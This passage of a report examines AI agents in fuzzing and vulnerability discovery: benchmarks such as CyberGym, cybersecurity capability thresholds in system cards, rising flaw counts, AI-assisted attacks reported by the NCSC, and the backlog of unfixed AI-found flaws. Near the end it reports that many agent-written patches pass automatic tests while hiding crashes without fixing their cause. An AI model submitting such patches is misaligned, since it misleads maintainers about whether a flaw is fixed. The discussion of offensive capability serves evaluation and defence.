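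Agents have therefore taken over much of the planning around input generation, but input generation is still necessary. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers apply agents to the parts of fuzzing that need reasoning, such as writing seeds and fuzz targets, rather than to its infrastructure. In DARPA's competition, five systems passed their agents' attempts, including failed ones, to a fuzzer in the hope that mutation would turn an input that nearly triggered a bug into one that did. Vikram and Padhye's coding agent went further and wrote generators that gained little from coverage guidance, but their study measured coverage of Java libraries, not vulnerabilities. Standalone tools that ask a model for programs without showing it the target's code now look dated.

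### Measuring capability beyond the first stage

Benchmarks for current models cover more of the steps toward an attack. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Input generators do a similar job, but the agent already knows there is a flaw to find. A high score shows that a model can turn a description into a failing input, which would help an attacker with published but unfixed flaws, but not that the model could have discovered the flaw or built an exploit for it.

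AI companies report results from tests like this in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and compare the results with thresholds for dangerous capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Neither TitanFuzz nor FuzzGPT attempts exploitation, so coverage and crash counts like theirs can't show whether a model has reached such a threshold.

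### Finding and fixing

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for the whole of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

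These figures cover flaws found by any method, so they do not show how many came from fuzzing. Some of the growth may come from more searching and reporting, and many of the extra flaws may be in software that few people use. The figures are still consistent with flaws having become much easier to find, while most remain of no interest to attackers.

The British government's evidence concerns the later stages. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a November report in which the National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all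 of them. Little of this activity depends on finding unknown vulnerabilities, so better input generators would not have made much difference.

For fuzzing, the more pressing problem is the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports may have been recent, and the ledger may be missing some fixes. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who cannot handle reports as fast as a model produces them.

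A backlog like this is dangerous because known flaws are easy to rediscover. In Böhme and Falk's simulations, 512 machines needed less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker with the same fuzzer therefore has a very good chance of finding flaws the defender has found but not yet fixed.

Models can also write fixes, though not always correct ones. In DARPA's competition, teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Cen Zhang and colleagues separately tested two simpler coding agents on the planted vulnerabilities and checked by hand the patches that passed every automatic test. Between 38% and 46% of these were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16% and 21% of patches were incorrect. Newer models may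 do better than these 2025 systems, but a maintainer who has received hundreds of reports still has to check each patch before releasing it.
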